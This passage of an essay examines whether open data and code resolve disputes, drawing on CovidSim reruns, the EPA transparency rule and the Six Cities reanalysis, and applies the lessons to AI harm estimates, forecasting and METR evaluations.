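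Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran Imperial's public code within weeks of its release. His certificate for CODECHECK, a project in which researchers rerun one another's code, reports that his results matched Imperial's, with differences mostly under 5%. This answered the claim that the published numbers were a product of bad programming. Critics could still object that the public code was a cleaned-up version of what Imperial had used in March, but given the match, the clean-up is unlikely to have changed the results much.

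Open code also let other researchers examine whether Imperial's model was a good guide to the epidemic. Rice and colleagues (2020), writing in the *BMJ*, reran the simulation and found that it would have matched later deaths well if it had assumed that each infected person initially infected about 3.5 others, rather than the 2.4 in Imperial's central assumption. The virus was spreading faster than the March report assumed, which is the opposite of what most critics of lockdown suspected.

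Edeling and colleagues (2021) varied the model's inputs in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters mattered most, and that the model could magnify uncertainty about them by up to 300%. The model also fitted observed data poorly. Readers who had worried about the age and style of the code would have learned far more from a table of those 19 inputs. Denim and the other prominent critics are not known to have withdrawn their objections after Eglen's check, and by then the argument was as much about lockdown as about software.

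### The American rule on open data

In April 2018, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed basing major regulations only on studies whose underlying data were available for others to check. Its head, Scott Pruitt, said this would end "secret science".

Supporters made the serious argument that EPA rules can cost industries billions of dollars, so those who pay should be able to test the evidence. Researchers in several fields had recently failed to replicate well-known findings, and many journals had started to ask authors for their data. Supporters also argued that agencies could protect privacy by removing names or by letting approved researchers see the records under supervision.

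Opponents thought the proposal was aimed at particular studies. The most important was the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults and found in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Studies like this support American limits on fine particles in the air. The researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, and removing names might not protect people whose home town, age and date of death remained in the file. The editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals jointly objected to the rule.

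John Ioannidis, one of the best-known critics of unreliable research, argued in *All science should inform policy and regulation* (2018) that the EPA's proposed transparency rule would exclude most existing science from decisions, because past researchers had rarely made their raw data available. Internal emails later showed that an EPA official who had come from the chemical industry's trade association worried that a strict rule would exclude industry's studies too, because companies keep much of their own safety data confidential.

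The Six Cities researchers had already let outsiders check their data without publishing it. In the late 1990s they gave their records to a new team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly. The team audited the data, found small errors and reported in 2000 that the main results held. It also tried other statistical models and tested other possible explanations for the higher death rates. This was a much stronger test than posting the data online, where it might have gone unchecked. Politicians were still accusing the researchers of secrecy almost two decades later.

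The EPA softened the rule before finalizing it in January 2021. The final version gave "greater consideration" to studies whose data were available, even if access was restricted, and allowed the agency's head to grant exemptions. This answered part of the objection, but a weak study with open data could still have gained an advantage over a strong one with private records. Within weeks, a federal judge in Montana threw the rule out because the agency had used the wrong legal procedure, so nobody learned how it would have worked. President Trump revived part of the idea in a 2025 executive order on "gold standard science".

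A developer could make the same demand of people who publish harm estimates. Suppose researchers used medical records and private conversations to estimate how often a chatbot had worsened users' delusions. The developer could ask for the raw data, knowing that they can't release it, and call the estimate unscientific when they refuse. Under GATHER, the researchers would only have to name whoever holds the data. They could also offer the records to an independent team, as the Harvard group did. If the developer rejects that offer, or doesn't release comparable data about its own safety claims, readers have reason to doubt that it wanted to check the estimate.

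### Whose minds moved

Access to the data and code helped critics find errors, including a bug that shifted AI 2027's forecast by nine months and a fault in Imperial's code. Critics also showed that two curves that match over the past can differ widely in the future. This mattered more than either error because correcting the code could not fix it. Berkeley Earth and the Health Effects Institute looked hard for errors that would overturn a result but didn't find any.

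Finding an error rarely showed how much it mattered. Denim treated one fault as a reason to retract everything, while Ferguson's defenders dismissed the fault before anyone had measured its effect. In both modelling disputes, rerunning the model showed how much the error changed the results.

The clearest changes of mind came from people who had worked on the analysis. Muller knew which data he had left out and which tests had failed, whereas Watts had to rely on Muller's account, and the team's publicity gave him a reason to distrust it. Lifland changed his mind after rerunning his own model. This pattern may partly reflect who speaks in public, because ordinary readers who become less suspicious don't write articles about it. Nobody surveyed readers before and after these disputes, so there is very little evidence for the common hope that openness at least wins over the undecided.

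### Agreeing on the method first

Psychologists call a study that opponents design together an adversarial collaboration. A critic who has approved the method in advance should find it harder to reject the result. Three of these five cases come close to being perfect tests of that idea.

Watts had given Berkeley Earth his station ratings and promised in public to accept its findings. His promise didn't specify which years the team would analyse, or what difference between good and bad stations would count as proof, so when the result came out, he could object to the 60-year period without contradicting anything he had agreed to. Participants in the forecasting project had precise questions and recorded in advance how the answers would change their estimates, but they said most of the answers wouldn't change them much. The motor industry helped to pay for the Six Cities reanalysis, which made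 it harder for the industry to call the reviewers biased, but other opponents of regulation had made no such commitment.

Advance agreement seems most useful for recording exactly what the two sides dispute. If a critic says beforehand that no feasible result would change her mind, the publisher learns that more data won't persuade her, and onlookers can judge whether her position is reasonable. If she names a result that would change her mind, she loses credibility if she later ignores it.

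For an AI evaluation, the agreement would need to be much more detailed than Watts's promise. Suppose a sceptic thinks that METR's time horizons are too long because its tasks are artificial. She and METR could choose a sample of tasks from real companies, decide who will time the people doing them and how to score cheating, and each write down the horizon they expect. They would also need to agree in advance what to do about broken tasks, since otherwise either side could discard tasks whose results it disliked. Because so few long tasks are available, they might find that no test they could afford would distinguish between their predictions, and it would be better to learn that before paying for one.
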